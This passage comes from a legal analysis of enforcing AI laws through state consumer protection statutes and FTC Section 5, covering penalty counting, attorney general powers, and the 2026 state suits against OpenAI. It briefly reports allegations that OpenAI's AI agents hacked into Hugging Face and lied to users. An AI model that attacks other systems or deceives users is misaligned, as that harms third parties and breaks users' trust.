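A plaintiff would argue that SB 53 has no clause barring the use of its rules as a basis for claims under other laws. The word "only" applies to an action to recover "a civil penalty described in this section", and a subscriber who asks for an injunction is not trying to recover that penalty. Neither is a district attorney who seeks the UCL's own penalty, which the California Attorney General lists as up to $2,500 per violation. The legislature had known how to write such a clause since at least 2018 but did not include one in SB 53.

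Section 5 of SB 53 also provides that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". This section is part of the law, but the legislature did not place it in any of the state's codes, so readers who look up only the codified penalty clause, for example in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, will not find it.

A developer would point to the word "existing" in the same sentence of section 5. Before SB 53, people could already sue over false advertising or negligence, and the sentence preserves those claims. No one could sue over a breach of a statutory safety framework, because the statute did not exist. On this view, the legislature meant to protect old claims without allowing new ones.

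The developer would also compare the two halves of the act. Employees who report dangers can bring civil suits and recover lawyers' fees, and these remedies add to those under all other state laws. The half on safety frameworks has neither provision. It also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the public records law, and lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. But private litigants could demand some of the same documents in a lawsuit.

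The plaintiff has the stronger case on the text. The UCL has long applied to statutes passed after it, so the right to sue over an unlawful practice is a right under existing law, even when the practice became unlawful only recently. The comparison with the employee provisions is the developer's best point, but it mainly shows that the legislature created no private right to sue in the half of the statute on frameworks, and a UCL claim does not require one.

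*Zhang* gives the developer little help, because the bar in that case rested on an earlier ruling about the insurance act, and there is no such ruling on SB 53. The developer's reading is also awkward, because if SB 53's penalty were the only remedy for a broken framework, the attorney general could collect $1 million from Larkmoor but could not use the UCL to get a court order requiring the testing.

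The argument for borrowing is simpler for smaller frontier developers. The penalty clause does not cover them, so the word "only" does not apply to them, and their duties have no more enforcement backing than those in AB 2013. Against borrowing, a small developer could cite the legislature's finding that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the legislature imposed duties on these companies, whereas the wholesalers and retailers in the packaging case were generally exempt.

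Even if the courts accept the plaintiff's reading, few subscribers would benefit, because it is hard to trace a loss of money or property to a skipped safety test. Larkmoor's local prosecutors would not need to show such a loss. SB 53 displaces rules that cities and counties adopt in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a district attorney who sues under the UCL is applying state law.

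In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the UCL and the state's public nuisance law in its caption. This is the most prominent UCL case against an AI developer so far, but it will not show whether anyone other than the attorney general can rely on SB 53, because he can use both the UCL and SB 53.

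### Why companies want the closing clauses and consumer groups resist them

A company that faces only the attorney general can negotiate with one office and may get time to correct a mistake. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to cure a violation if a cure is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Private plaintiffs have no reason to be as patient, especially when they can recover $1,000 per violation. Morgan Lewis warned operators that the private rights in Washington and Oregon increase their litigation risk.

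Broad definitions add to the worry. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed in *A view from DC* that a chatbot a company uses to build brand loyalty may easily meet Washington's definition of an AI companion. Even if an attorney general declined to sue over such a marginal case, a private lawyer might see an opportunity for a class action.

For these reasons, the industry coalition wanted AB 2013 to include a clause barring private suits. The clause would have made little difference in many states, where private plaintiffs cannot sue over a violation of just any law. But in California, its absence left the UCL available to private plaintiffs.

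Consumer advocates argue that one public office cannot watch a whole industry. In 2018 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, warned that his office would need more resources to enforce the new privacy act without private suits. The next year he backed SB 561, a bill that would have let consumers sue over any violation. It failed in committee, and the limit on private suits in section 1798.150(c) remained.

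The budget for Colorado's law gives the argument some support. The Colorado General Assembly made the attorney general the only enforcer of duties that apply to employers, lenders, landlords and others across the state, and gave the office $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, enough for two-fifths of one full-time employee. The sum may grow, since the law applies for only half of that year, but it suggests the legislature did not expect many cases at first.

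An exclusive enforcer also has to find out about a breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Private lawsuits would not fully solve this, since a subscriber knows even less about a developer's internal testing than the attorney general does. They would help more with companion chatbots, where the user or her family can see what the chatbot wrote.

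The case for private suits is stronger for some AI duties than for others, and legislatures have partly followed that distinction. California, Washington and Oregon let private plaintiffs sue under their chatbot laws, while California and New York leave the penalties in their frontier laws to the attorney general. Connecticut is the exception, since it bars private suits under its chatbot sections too.

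Colorado will produce some evidence on how enforcement by the attorney general alone works. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office filed and how many companies received a chance to fix violations. The reporting duty expires at the start of 2030, so the legislature can count on only two reports.

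## State consumer protection statutes and the attorneys general who use them

Outside California, few states have anything like the unlawful prong. If a company breaks an AI law that has no link to the state's UDAP statute, an enforcer has to fit the breach into the state's own definition of an unfair or deceptive practice, and these definitions vary considerably. Attorneys general use these statutes most, because they can investigate before they sue and can collect a civil penalty for each violation without showing that anyone lost money. In 2026, nine attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under such statutes, before California brought its own case.

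### How other states take in other laws

Florida's law comes closest to California's. Under section 501.203(3) of its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a violation may rest on rules the FTC has issued under the FTC Act, on the standards of unfairness and deception that the FTC and the federal courts apply, or on any other law, including a local ordinance, that bans unfair methods of competition or unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices.

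In California, a violation of almost any other law can also violate the consumer protection statute, but in Florida the other law must itself ban unfair or deceptive conduct. Larkmoor's chatbot rule requires companies to post a summary of their tests and does not mention unfairness. If Florida had passed that rule, a court would probably not find that a company violated the consumer protection statute just because it failed to post the summary. A rule against deceptive telephone sales would easily meet Florida's requirement.

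Florida's list also has a cut-off date, long set at July 1, 2017, which the legislature occasionally moves forward. Legislatures use such dates because many state constitutions limit how far they can delegate future lawmaking to Congress or a federal agency. A developer could therefore argue that a newer AI law falls outside the list, even if that law calls a breach deceptive, unless the legislature expressly linked it to the consumer protection statute.

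In Washington, a breach of another statute is unfair or deceptive "per se", meaning without further proof, only if the legislature has declared it so. For some years the state's courts had treated a practice as automatically unfair if it was illegal and against public policy. The state Supreme Court ended this in *Hangman Ridge Training Stables v. Safeco Title Insurance Co.* (1986), reasoning that the legislature should decide how a statute interacts with the Consumer Protection Act. Washington's chatbot law contains the required declaration. Under a law without one, a plaintiff would have to prove that the practice was unfair or deceptive.

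She could still try to prove that the conduct was unfair on its own facts. In *Klem v. Washington Mutual Bank* (2013), a case about a trustee who conducted a foreclosure sale, the same court confirmed that a practice can be unfair even if no statute regulates it.

Massachusetts has no list of prohibited practices. Since 1975 its highest court has asked whether a practice falls "within at least the penumbra" of a concept of unfairness established by, for example, a statute or the common law; whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous; and whether it causes substantial injury. The FTC had used these questions in the 1960s when it wrote a rule on cigarette advertising. Under this test, violating a statute is evidence of unfairness but does not automatically prove it, so the judge still has to look at what the company did.

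*Klairmont v. Gainsboro Restaurant* (2013) concerned a young man who died after falling down a Boston bar's stairs, which did not meet the building code. His parents relied on a regulation by the Massachusetts attorney general, under which breaking a law that protects public health or safety also breaks the consumer protection statute. The court held that a breach counts only if the conduct behind it was unfair or deceptive. The parents met that standard because the owners had knowingly left the stairs in a dangerous condition for more than twenty years.

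A Massachusetts judge following this reasoning would want to know why Larkmoor posted no summary. If an employee forgot to upload the page for a week, the breach would probably not be unfair. If the company had run the tests, seen the chatbot recommend lethal doses and kept the results off its website to protect sales, the case would be much closer to the one about the stairs.

New York has a version of the unlawful prong that only its attorney general can use. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the office sue any business that commits repeated fraudulent or illegal acts, and seek an injunction, restitution and damages. The attorney general could in principle use it to seek a court order against a developer that kept breaking the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers.

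Washington's rule is the easiest for a company to apply, since its lawyers can read an AI law and see whether the declaration is there. But if the legislature leaves out the declaration, courts will not supply it. Massachusetts's rule can cover a serious breach of almost any safety law, but the parties must argue over the facts, which makes the result harder to predict.

### What an attorney general can do that a subscriber cannot

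A subscriber who suspects that Larkmoor never tested its chatbot has to file a complaint before she can see any of its records. A federal court will dismiss the case at that stage unless her allegations make a violation plausible. In most states, by contrast, the attorney general can issue subpoenas, or similar orders called civil investigative demands, for documents and sworn testimony before deciding whether to sue.

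The company can ask a court to narrow such a demand, but courts require little to justify one. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a case about the FTC, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated." State courts often apply similar reasoning to attorneys general. This investigative power may be the most important one they have over AI developers, since the developers almost always hold the test results and internal messages that would prove a case.

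According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), state prosecutors reviewed the conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who opened fire at Florida State University in 2025. They then opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on April 21, 2026, and the attorney general filed a civil suit against the company six weeks later.

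Attorneys general can also apply public pressure before they sue. On August 3, 2026, fifteen states led by Iowa demanded that OpenAI explain how one of its experimental models had hacked into Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa sued the company ten weeks later.

An attorney general has less to prove in court than a private plaintiff. In Washington, a private plaintiff must prove five elements under *Hangman Ridge*: an unfair or deceptive act, its occurrence in trade or commerce, an effect on the public interest, an injury to the plaintiff's business or property, and a causal link between the act and the injury. The state must prove only the first three, as a Washington appeals court held in *State v. Kaiser* (2011). So the attorney general could sue over a false claim about chatbot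 testing even if every subscriber had used the product for free.

The attorney general can seek an injunction, restitution for consumers and civil penalties in the same suit, and can usually stay in state court. Federal law lets companies move most large consumer class actions to federal court, which many defendants prefer. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics Corp.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state's suit on behalf of its residents was not a "mass action" under that law, even though it sought restitution for their purchases.

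No attorney general's office has the staff of a large technology company's law firms, but an office can hire outside lawyers or join with other states. Attorneys from the private firm Keller Postman signed Florida's complaint against OpenAI alongside the state's own attorneys. In a typical multistate case, a few offices lead the investigation and share the documents, and one set of negotiations produces a settlement that each state files in its own courts under its own statute.

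The best-known multistate settlement is the 1998 tobacco agreement, which 46 states signed. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement of nearly every state's claims over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Companies benefit from such settlements too, because they can end dozens of cases at once instead of fighting them one by one under different laws.

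### What counts as one violation

The UCL's maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation looks small on paper, but section 17206, which sets it, does not define a violation.

California courts have long counted violations by the number of people affected. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the state accused a company of making many false statements while selling encyclopedias door to door. The California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the sales pitch, not the false statements in it. This kept the total lower than multiplying the two would have, but still let it grow with the size of the business.

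*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large the total can become. California sued the company and its subsidiary Ethicon over pelvic mesh, an implant that surgeons use to treat incontinence and prolapse. The trial judge found that the companies' instructions and marketing left out serious long-term complications that they knew about. He counted 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 violations of the state's false advertising law, which has its own $2,500 maximum. He then set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half of the maximum:

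275,195 × $1,250 = $343,993,750

On appeal, the companies won a reduction on one point. The judge had counted 33,565 conversations in which sales staff promoted the mesh to doctors, but the state had not proved what the staff said in them. The Court of Appeal removed those conversations from the count and left the rate alone:

241,630 × $1,250 = $302,037,500

The appeal therefore cost California about $42 million, all because the state lacked evidence of what was said aloud. The state had to show only that the marketing was likely to deceive, not that any particular doctor or patient had believed it. The court also rejected the argument that the fine was unconstitutionally large, noting that it was less than half of one percent of Johnson & Johnson's net worth.

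Courts sometimes count violations by the day instead of by the person or document. When California prosecutors sued the online retailer Overstock for comparing its prices with inflated ones, the trial judge set a penalty for each day the practice lasted. The total was just under $7 million for more than seven years, and an appeals court upheld it in 2017. The maximum penalty would have been many times higher if the judge had counted every customer who saw a comparison.

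Suppose Larkmoor now has a million subscribers in California who pay $20 a month. For one year, its sign-up page falsely claims that doctors have tested the chatbot. Every subscriber sees the page twelve times, once when joining and once at each monthly renewal. The table shows what the company could owe under different ways of counting violations.

| Unit the court counts | Violations | At $2,500 each | At $1,250 each |
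|---|---|---|---|
| The false page | 1 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| Each day the page was up | 365 | $912,500 | $456,250 |
| Each subscriber | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Each time a subscriber saw the page | 12 million | $30 billion | $15 billion |

*Jayhill* points to the third row. Larkmoor earned $240 million from these subscribers during the year, so even the lower figure in that row equals more than five years of that revenue. A judge would almost certainly not impose it. Section 17206 requires the court to consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's assets and net worth, and the court can set the rate as low as it likes. At $5 per subscriber, the penalty would be $5 million. Larkmoor's lawyers would still have to advise it about the billion-dollar figure when it decided whether to settle.

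Johnson & Johnson benefited from a gap in the evidence because sales staff leave few records of what they tell doctors. A chatbot company would rarely benefit in the same way, because it usually stores its conversations, along with the time and account for each. If the chatbot itself wrote something deceptive, such as a claim that it is a licensed therapist, prosecutors could in principle count every conversation containing that claim and prove each one from the company's logs.

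### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida filed the first of the nine state suits on June 1, 2026, in Highlands County state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release. Four of the complaint's ten counts rely on the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

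Florida's consumer statute excludes claims for personal injury and death. That may be one reason the state brought so many other counts, since the harms it alleges include suicides and mass shootings.

In the deception count, which is the simplest, the state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested, exaggerated what it could do, and made it sound human by having it use "I" and emotional language. The state also alleges that advertisements for using ChatGPT on farms, in family businesses and for health questions did not disclose that its answers can be wrong.

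The most specific evidence in the complaint concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The complaint alleges that the company moved the launch to the day before a planned Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and launched after Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. A court can compare a statement about testing with what the testers did, so such a statement is easier to prove false than a claim that a product is "safe".

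The unfairness count covers what OpenAI built and released, regardless of what it told the public. The state objects to the lack of age verification, to features that promote compulsive use, and to the availability of tips on self-harm and mass murder. It cites two tests from Florida's courts. Under the older test, a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious. Under the newer test, which comes from the FTC, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that the benefits do not outweigh.

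The choice between these tests could decide the count. Under the newer test, OpenAI can ask the court to weigh the harm to some users against the usefulness of ChatGPT to millions of others. The older test has no such step, which makes it more attractive to the state. But section 501.203 refers to the FTC's standards, so OpenAI can argue that the FTC's own test should govern.

The count accusing OpenAI of unconscionable practices looks like the weakest of the four. Under the Florida case law the state cites, unconscionability requires both a lack of meaningful choice and contract terms that unreasonably favor one side. OpenAI's take-it-or-leave-it terms of use fit the first requirement. For the second, the state points to misleading safety claims and missing safeguards, which are not contract terms.

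### A federal privacy law in a state claim

The remaining consumer count is the only one of the four that relies on another law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Among other things, this federal statute requires websites and online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC enforces it, and state attorneys general can sue under it in federal court, but parents cannot.

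Florida alleges that OpenAI breaks COPPA because ChatGPT starts collecting personal data as soon as a child begins typing, without notifying parents or getting their consent. Florida then uses section 501.203(3) to treat the alleged breach as a violation of state law. COPPA fits that section well because Congress wrote it to regulate unfair and deceptive practices.

The complaint is not entirely consistent about how it uses federal law. In its opening pages, the state disclaims any federal claim and says it cites federal statutes "only to underscore public policy" and the standards that inform its state claims. But in the COPPA count, it alleges that a breach of the federal act violates Florida's statute "by virtue of Section 501.203(3)". If a court accepts that argument, Florida will not have to persuade it separately that collecting children's data is immoral or harmful.

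The state would still have to prove the breach under COPPA's own terms. The act covers a service directed to children, or one whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and older. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of younger children in the state use it anyway, that they can sign up with a false birth date, and that OpenAI knows this. Knowing that some children must be lying about their age is not obviously the same as knowing that a particular user is nine, and the COPPA count may depend on that difference.

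Florida is seeking a permanent injunction that would bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 unless it meets five conditions. These conditions follow the main duties in the FTC's COPPA rule almost word for word. The injunction would put those general federal duties into a state court order against OpenAI, and Florida could enforce that order without the FTC.

The state also asks for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, four times the rate in the UCL. A violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The complaint does not propose a way to count violations. The maximum would be $200 million if a court found one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, and $20 billion if it counted two million Florida users, on the theory that OpenAI deceived each of them about safety.

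OpenAI's first response in court was to move the suit to federal court in Fort Pierce, arguing that the use of COPPA raised federal questions, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) explains. Florida asked for the case to return to state court.

In September the federal court agreed with Florida and found that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on the violation of a federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling is consistent with *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Thompson* (1986), in which the U.S. Supreme Court kept a negligence suit out of federal court even though the plaintiffs relied on a breach of federal drug labeling law. The Florida ruling is a useful precedent for borrowed enforcement because it suggests that an attorney general can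 use a federal statute as the predicate law and still have a state judge decide the case.

The ruling did not settle whether the COPPA count is valid. The federal court also held that "complete preemption" did not apply. This doctrine treats a state claim as a federal one when Congress has taken over a whole subject. Because the doctrine concerns which court can hear a case, OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA displaces Florida's claim.

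On September 28, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. The state wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT while the case continues, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

The part about new models goes well beyond the injunctions sought in the original complaint, which deal with data, warnings and false claims. It will also be harder to justify under a consumer statute. The act covers "trade or commerce", which includes advertising and offering a product, and a company still training a model has not offered it to anyone. Florida may do better with its public nuisance count, which does not depend on a sale.

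### Eight more states in October 2026

On October 14, 2026, eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the suits share the theory that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while it undermined safety in the pursuit of profit. The table covers all nine state suits and takes the statutes for four of them from *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026).

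| State | Law the state relies on | Deception about safety | Use of another law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, public nuisance and other common law claims | Yes | COPPA, through section 501.203(3) |
| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act and Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Yes | Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act |
| Iowa | Consumer Fraud Act | Yes | None reported |
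| Kansas | Consumer Protection Act | Yes | None reported |
| West Virginia | State consumer protection laws | Yes | None reported |
| Arizona | State consumer fraud law | Yes | None reported |
| Arkansas, Idaho and Montana | State consumer protection laws | Yes | None reported |

Nebraska is the exception because its attorney general, Mike Hilgers, accuses OpenAI of violating the state's design code for online services that children use, as well as its two general consumer statutes. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) lists the design code violation as a separate claim, so the state may be enforcing the code directly rather than through the consumer statutes. Either way, the design code lets Nebraska challenge how OpenAI built the product even if every advertisement was accurate, which a pure deception claim would not.

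The other seven states seem to have had little existing law to borrow from, as most legislatures have not passed a law on how companies must test chatbots. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach gave this as a reason for suing, noting that Congress had deliberated about AI for more than a year while people came to harm. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, made the related point about Florida's case that no law has an exemption for AI.

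The states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They make largely similar allegations, including that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches users on suicide or violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT urges teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

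The suits also cover the company's AI agents, which the states accuse of hacking into other companies and lying to users. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." These allegations are an awkward fit for a consumer statute. A company the agents hacked is not a customer OpenAI deceived, and a court cannot penalize a threat to civilization under a law about sales. The incidents are more useful as evidence, because they help the states argue that OpenAI's assurances about testing were false when made.

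Timing may make it harder for the states to get an injunction, because a judge will want to know whether the danger continues. The Associated Press noted that all of the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the new version is much safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. Even after a company fixes its product, it still owes penalties for past violations.

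OpenAI responded to the suits in public statements, saying that ChatGPT is for users aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the teenage version reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or practical tasks, and that they average less than 15 minutes a day on it. On the agents, the company said it was reviewing what it calls misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face.

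The figures on teenage use are a weak defense because the states' case is about a minority of vulnerable users, whom an average can easily hide. The age limit is more relevant, although the states will reply that OpenAI does little to check users' ages. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, claims there is no age verification at all.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." That is a fair objection to making rules by lawsuit. If Iowa wins an order that requires certain safeguards for teenagers, OpenAI's competitors can ignore it until someone sues them too. But every company that does business in these states already has a duty to tell the truth about what it sells, and the attorneys general are enforcing that duty.

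California's November 2026 suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these cases yet. OpenAI will probably find the October suits harder to move to federal court than Florida's. It failed to move Florida's even though it could point to a federal statute, and none of the eight states is reported to rely on one.

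## Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC act against companies anywhere in the country, so it could bring in one case the claims that nine attorneys general have brought against OpenAI in nine separate cases. But a breach of another law does not by itself violate Section 5, as it can under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

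### What counts as deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

Larkmoor's false advertisement that doctors had tested its chatbot would be an easy case. The company made the claim expressly, so the FTC would not have to work out what the advertisement implied. The FTC would only need to show that the claim was likely to mislead people, not that any customer believed it. The FTC also presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

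Implied claims are harder to prove. If Larkmoor's advertisement showed an actor in a white coat nodding at the chatbot's answers, the FTC might need a survey to prove that viewers took this as medical approval. Small print saying "not medical advice" would not necessarily protect the company, since many people read only the headline.

An omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading. The FTC said in 1983 that an omission can be lawful even when the missing information would have helped consumers. Larkmoor's failure to post its test summary would therefore not be deceptive by itself, even though it broke the state's chatbot rule.

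The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Its example of an unreasonable consumer was a buyer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company targets a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react, so it would judge an exaggerated cure claim aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on them. A companion chatbot that tells users it has feelings might mislead a lonely twelve-year-old without misleading the average adult.

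The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that buyers do not take seriously. But it refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery when a company used the phrase, among other inflated claims, to sell a television antenna.

### What counts as unfairness

A company's practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Under section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018), a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

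The Larkmoor user with the $9,000 hospital bill suffered a substantial injury. Larkmoor would argue that she could have avoided it by calling a doctor. The FTC would reply that people use the chatbot because they cannot tell good medical advice from bad, so she could not have known which answers to check.

Which benefits count depends heavily on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is offering a medical chatbot, Larkmoor can point to every user who got a useful answer. If it is releasing the chatbot without testing it for dangerous advice, the only benefits are the money and time Larkmoor saved by skipping the tests. An enforcer with a good case will therefore describe the practice as narrowly as the facts allow.

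### Why the FTC cannot borrow any law it likes

The FTC's old test of unfairness, which Massachusetts courts still use, was closer to California's unlawful prong. In 1964 the FTC asked, among other things, whether a practice offended public policy as set out in "statutes, the common law, or otherwise", according to a 2003 speech that the FTC published. The Supreme Court quoted this test with apparent approval in 1972, but in its 1980 policy statement the FTC made consumer injury the most important consideration.

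Congress wrote that priority into law in 1994, when it added section 45(n). The FTC may still treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as "a primary basis" for its decision. A Massachusetts judge can therefore give a breach of statute more weight than the FTC can.

If a developer breaks a law like AB 2013 by posting nothing about its training data, California's attorney general only has to show the breach. The FTC would have to show that the missing summary caused substantial injury, and it is hard to see how a reader lost anything by not learning which datasets a company used.

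Judges disagree about whether a finding of unfairness must still rest partly on public policy. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), which concerned a medical laboratory's leaked patient file, the federal appeals court in Atlanta wrote that the FTC must base such a finding on a well-established policy in the Constitution, statutes or the common law. In *FTC v. Kochava* (2023), a federal judge in Idaho held that the FTC did not have to allege a breach of another law or policy to challenge the sale of location data from phones. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) examines the dispute.

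The wording of section 45(n) does not settle whether a practice that meets its three conditions is always unfair. The FTC has no authority "unless" the conditions are met, which makes them necessary but not necessarily sufficient. On the Atlanta court's view, the FTC could use state AI laws as evidence of an established policy on safety testing, but it would still have to prove injury.

Congress can also make a breach of another statute count as a violation of Section 5, a federal version of a deemed violation. COPPA, the children's privacy law in Florida's complaint, works this way, and so does the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. Both laws let the FTC seek penalties for a first breach. No such federal law covers how developers test their models.

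### When the FTC can get money

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative law judges, whose decisions the commissioners review, or go straight to federal court. Its choice affects what it can recover (FTC, 2025). Congress set the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $53,088 by 2025.

| Situation | What the FTC must show | What it can get |
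|---|---|---|
| First violation of Section 5, in its own administrative process | An unfair or deceptive practice | An order to stop, but no penalty |
| Direct suit in federal court under section 13(b) | An unfair or deceptive practice | An injunction only |
| Suit for redress under section 19, after an administrative order | That a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds and damages for consumers |
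| Breach of an FTC rule, or of a statute that Congress treats like one | For a penalty, that the company knew or should have known the rule banned the practice | Penalties and redress |
| Breach of a final order | The breach | Penalties, with each day of a continuing failure counted separately |
| A practice that the FTC condemned in a contested case against another company | That the company actually knew the practice was unlawful | Penalties |

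In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FTC cannot use section 13(b) to collect money from defendants. Scott Tucker's companies had made more than five million payday loans whose fine print let them renew a loan automatically and charge the borrower again each time. A lower court ordered Tucker to pay about $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment because section 13(b) mentions only injunctions. Allowing the FTC to collect money under section 13(b) would also have let it avoid the conditions Congress put on refunds in section 19.

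Before that ruling, the FTC had used section 13(b) to recover money for about four decades. Suppose the FTC now finds that Larkmoor took $240 million from subscribers while falsely advertising that doctors had tested its chatbot. If the FTC goes straight to court, it can stop the advertisement, but Larkmoor keeps the $240 million. To get refunds, the FTC must start an administrative case within three years of the conduct, win it, wait for any appeal to end, and then file a second lawsuit to prove that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

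Most companies settle with the FTC. A company that signs a consent order does not admit liability, but it gives up its right to appeal, and it can agree to pay money that the FTC could not easily have won in court. The FTC then takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final.

The order matters most if Larkmoor breaks it. One breach that continued for a year could cost the company 365 × $53,088, or about $19.4 million, and more if a court counted violations by subscriber. In the largest example, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of a 2012 order.

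A consent order binds only the company that signed it. The last row of the table covers cases that a company contested and lost, and Congress expressly excluded consent orders. If the FTC settles with one chatbot company over false claims about testing, it cannot send the order to the company's competitors and then fine them for doing the same thing.

The FTC has also made companies delete models and algorithms built with data they should not have had. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app maker it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from them.

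Deleting a model could cost an AI developer far more than a penalty, since training a large model again may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. However, the FTC has obtained deletion through settlements, so it is uncertain whether it could impose deletion on a company that contests the case. Deletion would also be difficult to justify if the developer's only offense was a false advertisement, because it would not correct the false claim.

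### Four cases about AI products

The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a clear example of an unfairness claim about an AI system. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also said that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

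The FTC objected to Rite Aid's lack of precautions, not to facial recognition itself. It alleged that the company had used poor images and had not tested the system's accuracy, trained its staff properly or tracked errors. The shoppers could not have avoided the harm, since most did not know the system existed.

Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 data security order, which could have led to penalties, but the company was in bankruptcy and the settlement included no payment.

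The other three cases rest mainly on deception. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check it. A settlement announced in September 2024 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and prohibits it from claiming without evidence that its service works like a real lawyer.

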